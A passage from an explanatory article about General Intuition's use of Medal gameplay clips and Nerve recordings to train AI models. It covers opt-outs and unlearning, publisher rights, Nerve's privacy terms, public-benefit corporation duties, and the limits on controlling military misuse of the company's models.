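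An account setting can't protect everyone who appears in a clip. If a player opts out but a teammate doesn't, the teammate's clips may still show the player's username, character and messages.

### Can a player remove clips from a trained model?

Medal promises in its post that opting out "will remove all of your past data". This probably means that Medal takes the player's clips out of the collection it uses for AI, not that it deletes them, since losing them would be a considerable downside.

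Deleting the clips themselves is a separate process. Medal's *Privacy Requests (DSAR)* says players may have a legal right to deletion, depending on where they live, but may have to close their account to use it. Medal aims to answer most requests within 30 days and may keep some data for legal, security or fraud-prevention reasons.

Neither process necessarily changes a model that has already trained on the clips. Behaviour cloning adjusts one set of parameters to fit every example, so the model has no separate file for each player that engineers could erase. In the corridor example, 60 players out of 100 went left. If the company removes the clip of one of those 60 and retrains the model, the best probability for "left" falls from 60% to 59.6%. Without retraining, the model keeps using 60%.

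For most players the remaining influence would be tiny, though it could be larger in a rare scene that only a few people recorded. World models pose another risk because the pictures they generate could in principle reproduce a username or chat message from a clip.

The surest way to remove a player's data from a model is to train a new one without it, but doing that after every request would be far too expensive. Engineers can instead try machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to reduce the influence of particular examples, though it is hard to prove that none remains. A cheaper policy than retraining after each request would be to leave the player's clips out of the next version and retire the old one by a fixed date.

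Even that would not affect every copy, because distilled policies and customers' fine-tuned versions may still be in use. Data from a player who opts out today could still slightly influence a robot that a customer set up last year. Neither of Medal's help pages covers trained models, so players should probably assume that opting out affects only future training.

### What rights do game publishers have?

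Medal tells players that they own their data. That can settle ownership between Medal and the player, but a clip also contains the game's characters, scenery and music, which usually belong to its publisher. Publishers often let fans share clips because the clips advertise their games, though permission to post a clip on TikTok doesn't obviously include permission to train a commercial robot model on it.

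Whether a company needs that permission depends on the country. In the United States, a developer could argue that training is fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. EU law allows companies to copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out.

Publishers have less reason to object to an action model than to a world model, because an action model doesn't generate images of the game. De Witte relied on this distinction when he told GamesBeat in June, "We don't build models that predict pixels or compete with game developers." Two weeks later, the company released MIRA, its Rocket League simulator, which made the claim about not predicting pixels hard to maintain.

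For MIRA, however, Kyutai says the researchers had permission to use and distribute the recordings from Epic Games, which publishes Rocket League, and that the dataset contains no data from human players. The licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, lets others copy and adapt the data if they give credit, don't use it commercially and share any adaptation on the same terms. Commercial use of the Rocket League content requires separate permission from Epic, so a robot maker couldn't simply download the matches and train a product on them. General Intuition would presumably need a further agreement to sell a version of MIRA that still imitated the game.

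That arrangement would be difficult to repeat for the tens of thousands of games in Medal's archive. At one agreement per working day, covering 10,000 games would take 40 years, although a large publisher could sign for many games at once.

Publishers could also decide to use the data themselves. De Witte says he spoke publicly about its value because he wanted other games companies to benefit. GamesBeat notes that Arkadium, a puzzle game maker, plans to contribute its players' data to AI training. If more publishers see their players' actions as an asset, they may be less willing to let Medal supply that data to a sister company.

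Mobilegamer.biz's report on the September funding mentions the players' opt-out but no lawsuit over the clips. This is only weak evidence that nobody has sued over them, since a short article about funding could easily omit a lawsuit.

### What does Nerve record?

Nerve, the company's jobs platform, makes a much more explicit bargain. People earn money by playing games, controlling simulated robots or operating real ones remotely. The terms for gameplay appear in General Intuition's *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026), a draft from May that the company expected to revise before the public launch. They differ sharply from what Medal tells its players:

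| | Medal | Nerve, under the May draft |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None for sharing clips | Money for completed tasks |
| Record of actions | Descriptions such as "moved forward" | Every key press, with its time and duration |
| Ownership | The player | Nerve |
| After the player leaves | Opting out removes past data, according to Medal | Nerve keeps the recordings indefinitely |

Nerve's recordings could supply the precise timing that Medal's descriptions may lack. They are also more intrusive, because the software may capture voice and text chat. The recordings could include other people in a match who had not signed up or received any money.

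Only adults may join. Players can ask for their personal information to be deleted, but the draft excludes information inside the recordings from such requests. Instead, the company offers to separate a recording from the player's identity where this is technically feasible and doesn't reduce the recording's value for training. The company may pass recordings to researchers, partners and customers under contracts that restrict attempts to identify the players.

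Players' pay also depends on software that looks for signs of cheating and scores the quality of each session. The results can reduce or cancel a payment. A player who disagrees can ask for a person to review the decision within 30 days.

Nerve's terms are harsher than Medal's, but nobody can join Nerve just by overlooking a setting. Publishers may like Nerve less than Medal, because many games' licences allow only personal, non-commercial play, and Nerve pays people to play for a company's benefit.

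### What does public-benefit status require?

General Intuition is a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. GamesBeat links this status to the company's promise not to develop technology that replaces game developers, designers or artists.

The legal form alone doesn't require that promise. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups register, a company with this form names its public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company materially affects. The law doesn't fix how much weight each should get, and it broadly protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

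In a private Delaware company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. An artist who lost work to the company's software couldn't do so without shares. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require it to publish the report.

If General Intuition is a Delaware company, a ban on particular products in its charter or in a contract with a publisher would bind it much more firmly than its promise alone. A contract would give the publisher its own right to sue.

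It is also unclear what would count as replacing someone. The company's early customers use its models to replace hand-written behaviour trees. That could free designers for other work, or let a studio employ fewer of them. Medal suggests the company's agents could find bugs in games, which studios pay human testers to do. The promise's three groups don't include testers, unless "developers" means everyone who works on a game.

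De Witte accepts part of the criticism. He told GamesBeat that players are "rightfully upset because AI has only taken from us". But he thinks game companies should develop the technology themselves, because otherwise companies worth trillions of dollars will own it. That is a reasonable argument for building AI within the games industry, but doing so would do little to protect someone whose employer buys the resulting AI.

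### Can the company control how customers use its models?

De Witte has promoted search-and-rescue drones since the company's launch, and Medal's post mentions safer driving. Search-and-rescue drones and attack drones both have to fly through damaged buildings, avoid wires and approach people.

Autonomous weapons are already in use. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said AI had identified the targets. In a later attack, a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The chip's presence there shows how hard it is for a supplier to control a general-purpose component after selling it, even with American restrictions on exports to Russia.

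International rules offer little help so far. AFP's *'A moral red line'* (2026) previewed a United Nations conference in Geneva on possible limits and prohibitions. When the conference opened on 16 November, governments still had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that existing proposals also hold no one accountable when a weapon operates without a link to a human.

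A company that wanted to forbid lethal autonomous uses would first have to define them. If its model flew a drone towards a vehicle and a soldier decided whether to fire, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would allow that use, but a ban on all weapons would forbid it. The difference matters for an action model that only steers, because a customer can add the targeting software and the explosives separately.

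Contracts could list forbidden uses, prohibit resale, require customers to impose the same limits on their own buyers, and let General Intuition inspect machines and end the service. These terms would work best with established companies that have a reputation and assets to lose, and would do much less to stop a buyer who lied about the purpose or operated where General Intuition couldn't realistically sue.

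Access controls can take effect sooner. If the model runs on General Intuition's servers, the company can check who the customer is, keep records of use and cut off access. But video may not show a flight's purpose, since a drone approaching a person in the rubble may carry bandages or a grenade. So checking customers before they get access is likely to catch more misuse than checking their video.

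Many customers will also want to run the model on the machine itself, since a drone that depends on a distant server reacts late and may lose its connection. Once the model runs on board, General Intuition can no longer see each use. It could tie the software to registered machines and make the licence expire unless the customer renews it, but a skilled customer with physical access might remove those protections. The customer could also fine-tune the model for a task that the company never approved.

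For now, the company can control how its model is used in the simplest way, by working with a few partners it has chosen. It can ask each one what the machine will do and visit the site. That will become much harder if it opens the API to thousands of developers, as its plan to supply a base model for the whole industry requires.
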